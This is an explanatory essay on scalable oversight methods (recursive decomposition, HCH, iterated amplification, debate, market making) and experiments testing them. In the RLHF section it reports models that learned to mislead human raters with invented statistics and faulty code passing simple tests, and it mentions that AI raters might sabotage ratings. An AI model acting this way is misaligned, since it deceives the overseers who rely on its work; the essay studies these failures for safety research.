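# Keeping human judgement in the amplification of AI capabilities through decomposition, dialogue, debate and markets

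## Why human judgement needs help, and where a human can stand

In AI safety research, amplification means combining many contributions from a person with limited time and knowledge, with or without AI help, into a system that can do more than that person could alone. Its main use is supervising AI systems. Developers train these systems partly on people's judgements of which outputs are good, and those judgements stop being useful once the work is too hard for people to check. An amplification scheme reorganises the checking so that each person handles only a piece that they have the time and knowledge for. Depending on the scheme, that person may answer small questions, edit shared notes, judge a debate between two AI systems, or hold the opinion that a model learns to predict.

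Most of the proposals date from around 2018. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, made the human the judge, while Paul Christiano was also developing a method in which people divide hard questions into easier ones. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) added the forecasting approach. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, called these ideas "scalable oversight", meaning supervision that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. They also ran an early experiment on a plan by Ajeya Cotra, in which non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do and their results are then checked by experts or against known answers. On two sets of questions, people who could chat with an unreliable assistant scored about ten percentage points higher than the assistant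 alone, though each set had only four participants.

### When people cannot check the work

The usual way to train on human verdicts is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and training then pushes the first model towards outputs that the second scores highly. Irving and colleagues distinguish three kinds of task. People can do some tasks themselves, and a model can simply imitate them. People can't do others but can still judge the results. For example, someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can see whether it landed one. RLHF suits tasks that people can judge, but it offers no assurance on the third kind, where people can't tell whether a finished answer is right because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle.

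Ought, a research organisation that set out to use machine learning to help people think, described the limits of the two obvious training methods in *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*. A model that learns from worked human solutions can only be as good as the solutions people manage to write. If a model is instead rewarded for answers that seem good, it will produce answers that seem good but may not be.

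Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured that difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five paid readers had three minutes each to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. After RLHF, people approved outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one reading set-up, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

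The errors had become harder to catch, and the raters were not spending less time looking for them. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from after training. The trained model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent reasoning, and it wrote tangled programs that were faulty but passed the few simple tests the students tried. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the model improved and its remaining mistakes misled people far less, which suggests that the original reward caused the problem. Their models were small and the time limits tight, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the same mechanism still operates.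 In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small model trained on a larger model's verdicts got no more accurate, although the same model gained about five points when it was rewarded for correct answers. In one case, the larger model accepted a fluent answer that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

Experts with more than a few minutes also make mistakes, and sometimes they mark correct answers wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists and gave them to AI agents. The best agent, which ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49. The team had at first marked several of those 49 correct answers wrong, but the physicists looked again and found subtle errors in their own solutions.

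*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in published physics tests. On three test sets that draw on public exercises, physicists re-examined 152 apparent failures by a leading model and traced 148 of them to faulty questions, answer keys or grading. Many of those faults came from grading programs rather than people. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had the equal quantity (√6/18)P. The physicists did resolve the cases by looking closely, but these questions had definite final answers that could be rechecked, whereas one of Ought's examples, "How should I invest $100,000 to do the most social good?", has no answer key.

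*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, argues against leaving all the rating to AI systems, even though its AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences and individual people on 75.1%. People and AI systems make different mistakes, so a model that learns to exploit the weaknesses of one may not get past both. Human values also change, and people are by definition the better source on what people want. A capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. The argument about values seems the most durable, since it does not depend on how accurate AI raters become, but it is also the narrowest, because it gives no reason to have people check things that don't depend on values, such as arithmetic.

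### A worker with fifteen minutes

Ought turned the problem into one about algorithms. It imagines a helpful worker, H, who studied computer science at college and has no other special knowledge. H sits at a terminal, receives a task as text, and has 15 minutes to type a reply before leaving for good. Ought assumes that all workers are helpful and know the same things. Neither is true of real workers, but the assumptions set aside pay and talent and leave only the question of how to organise the work. H then behaves like a mathematical function that takes text as input and returns text.

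A mechanism f(x, n) takes a task x and returns a solution after calling H at most n times, with any amount of ordinary computation between calls. Ought wanted to know whether some f gives better and better solutions as n grows, including on tasks that no single H could do.

The simplest mechanism makes one call:

f(x, n) = H(x)

This solves only what a person can solve in 15 minutes. Raising n changes nothing, because the mechanism never uses the other calls.

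A chain of calls does better. For three workers, Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* writes it like this:

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

The formula reads from the inside out. The innermost worker sees the task, a note that two calls remain, and a blank starting answer marked "init", and writes a partial answer. The next worker sees the task, the partial answer and a note that one call remains, and revises the answer. The last worker delivers the result. Enough workers can do a good deal of sketching and correction.

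The weakness is that one worker's understanding reaches the next only through notes, and writing and reading those notes takes time from the 15 minutes each worker has to think. If a task requires close reading of a long book, the fortieth worker can either spend the whole session reading the notes of the previous thirty-nine or rely on a summary, from which an earlier worker may have dropped the detail that matters. Some tasks can't be started at all, because their input, such as a list of a million items to sort, won't fit into the text that the first worker receives. A later worker who has no time to recheck an early claim will also build on any mistake in it.

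Ought therefore considered richer mechanisms, in which workers might open stored material a piece at a time or pass sub-questions to further workers, who can do the same. With no limit on calls, this arrangement is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". Ought thought it reasonable to expect that no such mechanism can match every other way of solving problems. If one could, a task that now takes a person years of learning could be done by many people who each spend no more than fifteen minutes learning.

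An amplification mechanism that works may still need hundreds of human steps for one answer, which is too slow for everyday use. Distillation addresses this by training a faster model to reproduce the amplified system's answers. That model can then assist the human in the next round of amplification, so each round starts with better help than the one before.

### Four positions for the human

The human overseer is the person whose judgement a scheme is meant to extend. In recursive decomposition, which splits a question into sub-questions until someone can answer each directly, the overseer acts as a worker who answers a small question. The worker might read three sentences and say whether the first two imply the third, without knowing what larger question depends on the answer. The worker sees only a workspace, which is a limited page of notes, questions and answers.

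A person can also contribute to shared work. Ought's *Dialog Markets* describes a system in which a user chats about a problem, such as how to find a better job. Behind the chat, human helpers, learning algorithms and specialised programs edit a shared set of notes. Each helper makes edits without being responsible for a whole answer, and a market pays for each edit according to how helpful it was.

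In debate, two AI agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent gains by pointing out flaws in the other's answer, so the judge does not have to find them. Irving and colleagues argue from complexity theory that this could let a limited judge settle questions far too hard to check directly. For debate to work, lies must be harder to tell than to refute.

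In market making, the overseer is the person whose opinion a model predicts. In Hubinger's proposal, one model, the predictor, forecasts what the human will think about a question at the end of the process, while another, the arguer, looks for the statement that would move the human furthest from that forecast. The two models repeat this until the forecasts stop changing. Developers then discard the arguer and use the predictor to answer new questions without consulting anyone. If the human is easy to persuade of something false, an accurate predictor will give that false answer.

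### Whether the human is really in the loop

A scheme's diagram can include a person who makes no difference to what the scheme does. A useful test is whether a different human judgement would have changed the result or what the model learned. The test includes learning to cover cases like market making, where nobody consults the human about a particular answer but the human's opinions shaped the model that gives it. The test measures influence rather than accuracy, so a judge fooled by a clever argument still counts as being in the loop.

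A debate with a human judge passes this test easily. The game is zero-sum, and the human's verdict decides which agent wins. Had the judge chosen the other side, training would have reinforced the other agent's arguments.

The fact-checking system that Jain and colleagues built is harder to classify. It covered 1,918 sentences from an AI system's answers. The AI rater's rating was final when its confidence was above 0.62, so people could not change the outcome for roughly 85% of the sentences. A majority vote of human raters decided the other 280, and it was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised accuracy on the whole set slightly, from 87.7% to 89.3%.

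Even on those 280 sentences, the human contribution could shrink. Raters who saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI had got wrong. They tended to repeat its errors, and a rater who does that adds little to the AI's own opinion. Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence showed no such decline, and with their votes the system reached 91.3%. People also influenced the system at an earlier stage, because the researchers chose the 0.62 cut-off using reference labels from careful human raters, and different labels could have moved it. Whether people are in the loop here therefore depends on which people and which sentences one means. The same doubt applies to debates in which a model trained on human verdicts does most of the judging, an arrangement Irving and colleagues proposed because human time is expensive.

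### The adding task

All four positions are easy to compare on an arithmetic task. Suppose that someone wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. An AI system can read the whole list and state a total. H can reliably check a proposed sum of two numbers, but only one such sum at a time. The adding task is to arrive at the correct total under that limit, even if the AI system's total is wrong.

The human work that a scheme for this task requires can be measured by the number of additions that people check and the amount that any one of them must read. At some point in the scheme, someone also accepts a figure without having checked it. Everyone agrees on what a correct total is, so if a scheme fails here, the problem is how it uses H.

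## Recursive decomposition into questions a person can answer

In recursive decomposition, each person reads only one question and the answers to any sub-questions they asked other workers, so no one has to read the long trail of notes that slows down a chain of workers. The human overseer answers small questions and works out how to split larger ones.

### A single workspace

Ought's example is the question "What is 351 × 5019?" The first worker opens a workspace with this question at the top, an empty body underneath and a blank space for the reply. She can reply straight away, or she can type a sub-question into the body. A sub-question goes to a different worker, in a new workspace of the same shape, and the answer then appears in the first worker's workspace. By the time she replies, it contains the following:

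| Part of the workspace | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | What is 351 × 5019? |
| Sub-question | What is 300 × 5019? Answer: 1,505,700 |
| Sub-question | What is 50 × 5019? Answer: 250,950 |
| Sub-question | What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019? Answer: 1,761,669 |
| Reply | 1,761,669 |

The worker who answered 50 × 5019 may have asked someone else for 5 × 5019, but the first worker sees only the answer, 250,950, and relies on it. Her own contribution is the plan to split 351 into 300 + 50 + 1 and add the three products.

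Her 15 minutes can't include the time other workers take, or the whole group would have to finish within those 15 minutes. Ought's preferred solution is to stop the clock at each sub-question and give the workspace to a new person when the answer arrives. The new person doesn't know what the previous one was thinking, so workers can leave notes. Workers share only questions, notes and answers, so the workspaces record everything that passes between them. Ought wanted this record because a model could later learn from it.

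### From one workspace to a tree

Sub-questions can lead to further sub-questions, forming a tree that could grow forever, so Ought gives each workspace a budget of calls. A worker with 100 calls might allow 30 of them for one sub-question. If the workers who answer it use only 12, the other 18 come back to her. She has to guess which sub-questions will be hard before anyone has worked on them.

Some material is too large to put in a question. Ought handles this with pointers, which are short labels that stand for stored data. If the first worker writes "What is [300] × [5019]?", the next one sees "What is #1 × #2?" and can either open #2 to see the number or pass the label on unopened. A book can be stored as a few sentences followed by a pointer to the rest, which is stored the same way. A worker can then ask for a summary of a novel, or have a million items sorted, without ever seeing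 all of it at once.

With pointers and sub-questions, the workers can carry out any algorithm that a computer can. Ought concludes from this that if the group fails at a task, it is because people working in short sessions can't come up with the right program, not because the group can't run it.

Reflection addresses problems that no single worker can see by giving a worker a pointer to the entire tree so far. She can ask other workers about it, for example whether any part of the work searched through more than a million possibilities. Ought worried that this might be circular, because understanding a large computation is itself a hard problem that the group has to solve in small pieces.

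Without meta-execution, one worker reads a workspace and chooses an action, such as a sub-question to ask. Meta-execution gives that choice to a second group of workers, none of whom reads the workspace directly. The system asks them "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 represents the workspace as pointers to its words, and each word as pointers to its letters. The workers open only the pointers they need and agree on the one action that a single worker would have chosen.

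Examining a text in fragments is partly a protective measure. If a text would mislead or disturb anyone who read all of it, a group whose members each see only a fragment may avoid the effect. However, every step of the original tree then needs a tree of its own, and people can no longer use their ordinary ability to understand a sentence at a glance. The protection is also incomplete, since the group could piece a manipulative argument together from its fragments and then act on it.

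HCH is the limit in which nobody's budget ever runs out. As an equation, with q as the question:

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

HCH's answer to a question is whatever H would reply if H could ask HCH any sub-question. Nobody can build this, but it gives a precise meaning to what a person would conclude with unlimited help. It would also be extremely powerful. Harth (2020) notes in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate* that HCH could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation. However, in a comment on paulfchristiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), cousin_it pointed out that many different systems might satisfy the definition, some of them strange. For instance, if H always passed the question on unchanged and repeated the reply, any reply would fit.

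### Adding 1,024 numbers with a tree

In the adding task, the first worker receives a pointer to the list. She asks for the sum of the first 512 numbers and the sum of the last 512, then adds the two answers. The two workers below her split their halves in the same way. At the tenth level, each worker adds just two numbers from the list. The levels hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 workers, for a total of 1,023, and each worker does one addition. A budget of 1,023 calls is exactly enough, since the first worker uses one and gives 511 to each half.

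No one adds more than two numbers, and with enough people the work takes ten rounds, because everyone on the same level can add at the same time. Ought also describes going through a list one number at a time, which takes just as many additions, but they must be done one after another. In the tree, the first worker accepts two subtotals, each covering 512 numbers, without checking any of the additions that produced them.

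So far, the AI system's own total has not been used. The answer comes entirely from people working through the tree, which would take an impractical amount of human labour for any harder question.

### Training a model to replace the branches

If every worker asks two sub-questions, a tree thirty levels deep needs about a billion workers. Ought points out that automating 90% of the steps wouldn't solve this, because a tenth of an exponentially large tree is still exponentially large. A model has to take over entire branches instead.

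Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, set out a way to train such a model one level at a time. They called it iterated amplification. In the notation that later summaries use:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

A[n] is the model after n rounds. Amplify(H, A[n]) is a person, H, who can ask copies of that model sub-questions, and Distill trains the next model on the answers they produce together. Each round runs only one level of the tree, a person and her direct helpers. But the helpers were trained on the answers of a person with helpers of her own, so ten rounds can replace ten levels.

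*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. Its network suggested moves, a slow search used the suggestions to find better moves, and the network then learned to suggest the better moves directly. In Go, the rules determine who won, but Christiano and colleagues wanted to train models on questions that have no such rule, like whether a proposed transit system is a good one. They need a human because their method leaves the definition of a good answer to the person who decides how to combine the sub-answers, often by weighing costs against benefits.

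In round one, the model answers at random, so H ignores it. In the adding task, she adds pairs of numbers herself, and the model learns to do the same. In round two, she receives lists of four numbers, asks the model for the sum of each pair and adds the two replies. By round ten, she has the full list of 1,024 numbers and adds two subtotals from the model, each covering 512. She still does only one addition per question, but a mistake in either subtotal now affects her answer and what the next model learns from it.

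Harth stresses that the models improve from round to round while the person, H, stays the same. But her work changes. On a question about transit, she might begin by giving her own rough opinion, and by round ten she might be coordinating models that estimate costs and passenger numbers. She might not do even that for most questions, because Christiano and colleagues saved human time by training a second model, H', to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how she would combine the answers. H' then produced most of the training data. The researchers expected that a sufficiently advanced model could eventually suggest the sub-questions too.

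After deployment, the trained model answers alone and no person sees the question. Developers could keep H working with the final model on important questions, which would be slower but should give better answers.

*Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the method, observes that the formula includes a human in every round. In the adding task, her judgement has little effect on what the model learns, because anyone competent would add the same way. It matters much more on the transit question, where she decides, for example, how much a shorter journey is worth compared with the disruption of building the line.

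### What has to be true for the result to be trustworthy

The argument for trusting a model trained this way assumes that people give sound answers to small questions, that every large question splits into smaller ones that people or earlier models can answer, that sound answers to the parts combine into a sound answer to the whole, and that distillation preserves the behaviour of the person and her helpers. If all four assumptions hold in every round, the final model gives the answers that the person would have reached with much more time and help.

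### Mistakes in small answers

People make mistakes even on easy questions, and a large tree gives them many chances. Suppose that each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, that mistakes are independent, and that one mistake spoils the result. For 1,000 steps, the chance that all are right is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

All 1,023 additions in the adding task come out correct about 36% of the time. To be 99% sure of the total, people could make only about one mistake in every 100,000 additions. Splitting the work over ten levels doesn't help, because the chance of a mistake depends on how many additions there are in all.

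Errors still accumulate when a model is trained in rounds. If the model is wrong on 1% of its subtotals, a person who relies on two of them is wrong almost 2% of the time, before counting her own mistakes. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their experiments, where accuracy fell slightly with each added level. A model may learn to ignore a person's occasional slips, since slips that follow no pattern are hard to learn, but it will learn a mistake that she makes every time.

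The obvious response is to have more than one person do each addition. The table below shows the effect this would have, assuming pessimistically that everyone who gets a given addition wrong writes the same wrong answer.

| How people do the adding task | Additions by people | Chance of a correct total |
|---|---|---|
| One person does each addition | 1,023 | 36% |
| Three groups each do the whole task, and the majority total wins | 3,069 | 29% |
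| Three people do each addition, and the majority answer wins | 3,069 | 99.7% |
| A second person checks each addition and catches 99% of mistakes | about 2,046 | 99% |
| People repeat each addition until one answer is two votes ahead | about 2,050 | 99.9% |

Voting on the final total makes things worse, while the same number of additions nearly guarantees success if people vote at each step. The difference comes from the conditions of the Condorcet jury theorem, an old result about majority votes. In its classical form, as *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) describes it, voters choose independently between two options, and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Larger groups then make better decisions. A single addition meets these conditions easily. A whole tree that is right 36% of the time doesn't, so a majority of such trees is even less reliable than one.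 (With many trees the correct total might still stand out, because wrong totals would mostly differ from each other, but people would have to do far more additions.)

The last row of the table uses a rule from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. If each vote is right with probability p, and voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead, the correct answer wins with probability

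p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The required lead grows very slowly with the number of steps. If each vote is 99.9% accurate, a lead of two gives about a 99.9% chance of completing a thousand additions without an error, and a lead of three gives the same chance for a million. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three to have a small language model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The model made more than a million moves, one per call, without an error.

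This is good evidence that voting can control random mistakes in a very long task. It is much weaker evidence for recursive decomposition as a whole, because the researchers divided the task into single moves in advance and put the strategy for solving it into every prompt. Each step also had one correct answer, so matching answers could be counted as votes. If five competent people list the main risks of a bridge design, they may write five different but reasonable lists, and someone has to judge which lists mean the same thing, or which is best.

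Mistakes that people share are harder to deal with. If one addition in a thousand contains a digit that everyone misreads, no amount of voting will raise the chance of a correct total above 36%. Meyerson and colleagues found that certain steps attracted repeated wrong answers from their model, particularly when its replies rambled or broke the required format. Discarding those replies reduced the problem, but one step still took 18 rounds of voting. People who share training or a misconception may all give the same wrong answer without any such warning sign. Ought's plan to save and reuse replies could also spread a mistake to every workspace that needs the saved answer.

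Another reply is to keep the questions very short, which leaves less to misunderstand and less room for manipulative text. Ought saw this as safer and easier to automate, but suspected that workers would need more detail than its own examples gave. A person who sees only a few words may misread the question and give a sensible answer to a different one.

### Tasks that may not split

Harth's "Factored Cognition Hypothesis" is that every question breaks into easier sub-questions whose answers settle it. Arithmetic clearly satisfies this. The best candidates for exceptions are problems that people solve by learning slowly. A worker who opens a mathematics textbook in the middle for 15 minutes lacks the concepts that a reader builds up over weeks of simpler exercises, and Ought admitted that it wasn't clear how to replace that learning with written notes. People also check political claims with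 hunches that they can't put into words, and some solve a puzzle in the shower after giving up on it the night before.

Christiano and colleagues reply that a split is useful if it brings even a small improvement. If ten copies of a model working with a person do 10% better than one copy alone, the next model has something to learn. The copies can work one after another when a task can't be done in parallel. Human organisations outperform individuals even though their members compete for promotion and pursue private interests, and the copies do neither. For the transit question, Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree that separates usefulness from cost, then construction from maintenance, then the different kinds of maintenance.

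This reply lowers the standard for any single round, but the method still needs some improvement in every round. Harth points out that if the questions at one level of difficulty don't split into questions at the level below, progress may stop there. This becomes more likely as the rounds go on, because the person never improves. A useful split might exist that the person isn't clever enough to find.

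One answer is for a worker to ask for help with the splitting, first asking "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and then asking someone else to carry out the approach that comes back. With a larger budget for the first question, the group can find better approaches, including ones that H would not have thought of. But if a model proposes the split and other models answer the parts, H's only role is to approve a plan that she could not have made and may not be able to assess.

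Ought also concedes that some tasks are much harder to decompose than to do directly. A speaker of a language can see in a second whether one sentence contradicts another. If none of the workers spoke the language, they would have to build up the meaning of each sentence from its smallest phrases, following explicit rules. Ought accepted the enormous number of steps because it never planned to run such a tree of subquestions directly, but someone would still have to work out the rules.

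Some decompositions are too large to be useful in training. A fast model can match HCH at chess only if there is a quicker way to find good moves. Harth thinks such shortcuts exist for many tasks but not all.

### When nobody sees the whole

The result can be wrong even if every worker does a good job. Suppose the first worker in the adding task asks for the sums of the numbers from 1 to 512 and from 512 to 1,024. Everyone below her adds correctly, but the total counts 512 twice. Voting on the additions would not reveal the error, because they are all correct. In the transit example, the people estimating construction costs and those estimating maintenance might both include the same tunnel repairs, or both leave them out.

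Responsibility is also uneven. If the first worker combines good sub-answers badly, the final answer is wrong. A worker further down can do almost as much damage if those above her rely on her answer without noticing how uncertain it was. As one remedy, Ought considered letting later workers reopen and revise finished workspaces, which leads towards schemes in which people edit shared notes.

Recursive decomposition deals with faults mainly through reflection, in which workers ask questions about the work itself. A worker could ask whether any number appears in both halves of the list, and others could check that without reading everything. This works well when someone suspects a particular fault. It is less convincing for faults nobody has thought of, because the people looking for them have the same short sessions and limited view as everyone else.

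A more general reason for optimism is that a tree can produce a harmful answer only through steps that people considered reasonable, whereas a model trained purely on results might reach one in any way. Ought called this a better starting point but "far from a guarantee".

### What distillation might lose

The reassurance about reasonable steps applies only to the tree, which the trained model doesn't follow. The model learns to produce the same answers, and Christiano and colleagues expected it to find its own way to them. They needed this flexibility because solving every part of a problem separately is often inefficient. As a result, H can see the model's answers in round ten but not how it reached them. A model could match the amplified human on every training question and behave differently on others.

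According to *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, developers can now fairly easily reproduce most or all of a model's performance by training a weaker model on its outputs. Redwood is interested in this partly as a way to remove misalignment, because it hopes the weaker model will learn the skills but not the unwanted goals. But if skills can carry over without bad goals, they might also carry over without the good intentions of the person the model imitates, which would be a problem for iterated amplification.

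The usual reply is that H has an advantage over the model she is training because she has several copies of its predecessor to help her inspect it. Ought expected that, in addition to examples of good answers, she would need to search for questions on which the new model fails and use tools that show what happens inside it. The plan is plausible, but it depends on techniques that the formula doesn't include.

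The risk also depends on the training method. A commenter on *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* considered the method safe if each model imitates the amplified human, and unsafe if it is instead trained to get a high rating from her. Training on ratings brings back reward hacking, though with a better-equipped judge. Such training may be hard to avoid. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need rewards, and Ought thought rewards would be needed to compete with other ways of training AI.

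## What happened when recursive decomposition was tried

The first experiments on iterated amplification involved no people. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues used a hand-written program in place of the human, H, to split each question and combine the answers. In later trials, people judged the steps of an argument or rated summaries of parts of a book. By 2025, language models were splitting tasks and answering the parts without human help.

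### A program in place of the person

The 2018 model learned five tasks about small mathematical structures, such as finding the shortest route between two points in a network. One of them resembles the adding task. A function gives a value of −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits, and the task is to find the sum of the values over all strings that match a pattern. The pattern `0**1**` matches 16 strings, because each star can be 0 or 1. The program replaced the first star with 0 and got the model's answer for the new pattern, did the same with 1, and added the two answers. When a pattern had no stars, the program looked up the function's value for that string.

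The model learned from these combined answers without being given the correct ones. It mastered all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. The program handled 6,000 to 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues expected a similar saving on realistic tasks, because splitting a question with a model's help is easier than answering it without help.

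This is good evidence that a model can learn a long computation from single-level splits. However, the program already had a sound way to split every question. The researchers acknowledged that their results do not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

### Judges who see one step of an argument

Ought ran trials with people and no machine learning. In one, called relay programming, people collaborated on puzzles in the style of Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists this trial without giving results. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports a different trial in detail.

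An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, out of subclaims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes that undermined each step. Other participants judged the steps one at a time. One judge might estimate how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, while another might assess one subclaim from the quotes for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

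Ought analysed 2,722 judgements of 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. People who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. When judges assessed quotes and subclaims, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only one of the false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. A simpler version with quotes but no subclaims reached 65%, and Ought could not say whether adding subclaims had helped.

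Even the 69% is optimistic, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. The rule relied almost entirely on the most sceptical judge of each step and rejected a claim if that person's estimate was below 23%. Two other rules gave 59% and 55%, while rejecting every claim would have given 51%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, including false ones. The trial also did not test whether people who see only part of the material can find a good way to divide up a problem, since the experts who built the arguments had read the whole review.

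### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, combined human judgement with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and continued until a single summary covered the book. The model also received its summaries of earlier parts as context for later passages.

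People wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared summaries the model had written, and the researchers trained it towards the ones people preferred. Each of these tasks typically took 10 to 15 minutes. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average and summarising it another hour, so a judgement about a whole book would have taken over 50 times as much human time.

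To test the model, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, scores that human-written summaries also sometimes received. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and many read like lists of events.

A model trained with human feedback on only the first group of passages in each book, and on the summary combining them, summarized whole books about as well as one trained with feedback at every level. Feedback higher in the tree was harder to use. The last model trained on whole trees was worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not explain why. They noticed that raters agreed with each other less when the summaries they read were less coherent.

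At the higher levels, people compared each summary with the summaries below it, not with the book. A rater could therefore approve a faithful summary of misleading summaries. Whole-book scores were lower than the scores for any of the separate parts, as one would expect if errors build up. Wu and colleagues thought letting raters consult the original text might help, but they did not try it because their models could take in too little text at once and it would have made the raters' job harder.

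### Models that split their own tasks

Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, which takes about a million moves, using a decomposition that people had chosen. In 2025, leading reasoning models that attempted the whole puzzle at once failed beyond five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

Voting works best when each call produces a single move. An attempt at several moves is less likely to be entirely correct, so the number of attempts needed to get enough correct votes rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

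Meyerson and colleagues tested how well models carry out a known strategy, which they distinguished from the insight needed to find one. In a preliminary experiment, they had some models propose ways to split the multiplication of two large numbers into two simpler problems, and had others vote on the proposals. The researchers called the results promising.

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) left decomposition entirely to the model. Their system stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes short programs that open parts of the text or send them with a question to other model calls. This resembles Ought's pointers, except that no human worker decides what to open or ask.

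Formal definitions published in 2026 make the resemblance clearer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, the running model reads only an "active frame", which plays the role of a workspace. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* describes a model that pauses when it asks a sub-question and later receives only the answer. The paper's definition assigns no answer to a computation that never finishes. This rules out the case in which H passes the question on forever, which the definition of HCH allows.

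The table below gives some of the scores that Zhang and colleagues reported, out of 100. OOLONG questions depend on nearly every line of a long text, OOLONG-Pairs questions are about nearly every pair of entries, and CodeQA questions are about large collections of code.

| Model and test | Model alone | With code, no sub-questions | One level of sub-questions | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
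| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the improvement came from opening the text through code, before the model had delegated anything. Sub-questions added another 32 points for GPT-5 on OOLONG-Pairs, but they made Qwen3-Coder worse on CodeQA. Qwen3-Coder often made programming errors, and more levels meant more places where those errors could spoil the result. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the core experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also describes models that asked redundant sub-questions, broke the required format and took far longer to finish.

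Deciding how to split a problem well was sometimes the hardest part. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone and 50.6% when it could split the problems itself. Its chess score rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0% to 5.6% and its computer science score from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to split the problems, its mathematics score rose to 32.0%, its computer science score to 46.0%, and its overall score to 65.6%.

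This fits the trade-off that *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes in its survey of related methods. A split that people design in advance is predictable but can't adapt to the question. A model can adapt its split, but it may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one.

Models can also learn from other models how to split up tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, and its scores on four unrelated tests rose by a median of 28%. This is close to distillation, but the small model learned from a system with no person in it.

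### Capability, checking and control

A system can become more capable without becoming easier to check, and even when people can check its work, they may have little influence over it. These results therefore don't necessarily support decomposition in general.

The strongest evidence is about capability. Models solved problems piece by piece that they could not solve whole, particularly when the text was very long or the task had a great many simple steps. Nearly all of this evidence comes from systems in which no person judged the pieces.

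In the trials where people did the judging, checking took less effort but was not necessarily more accurate. Ought's judges could catch false claims about a review by reading a few quotes from it, but they also rejected more than half of the true claims. In the book trial, a reader who doubted a statement could trace it down the tree to the original passage. This helps more with false statements than with omissions, which leave nothing to trace. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that splitting work into very small steps would make AI systems easier to audit and limit what any one call could do, though they did not test this. Zhang and colleagues say that guardrails for their system remain largely unexplored.

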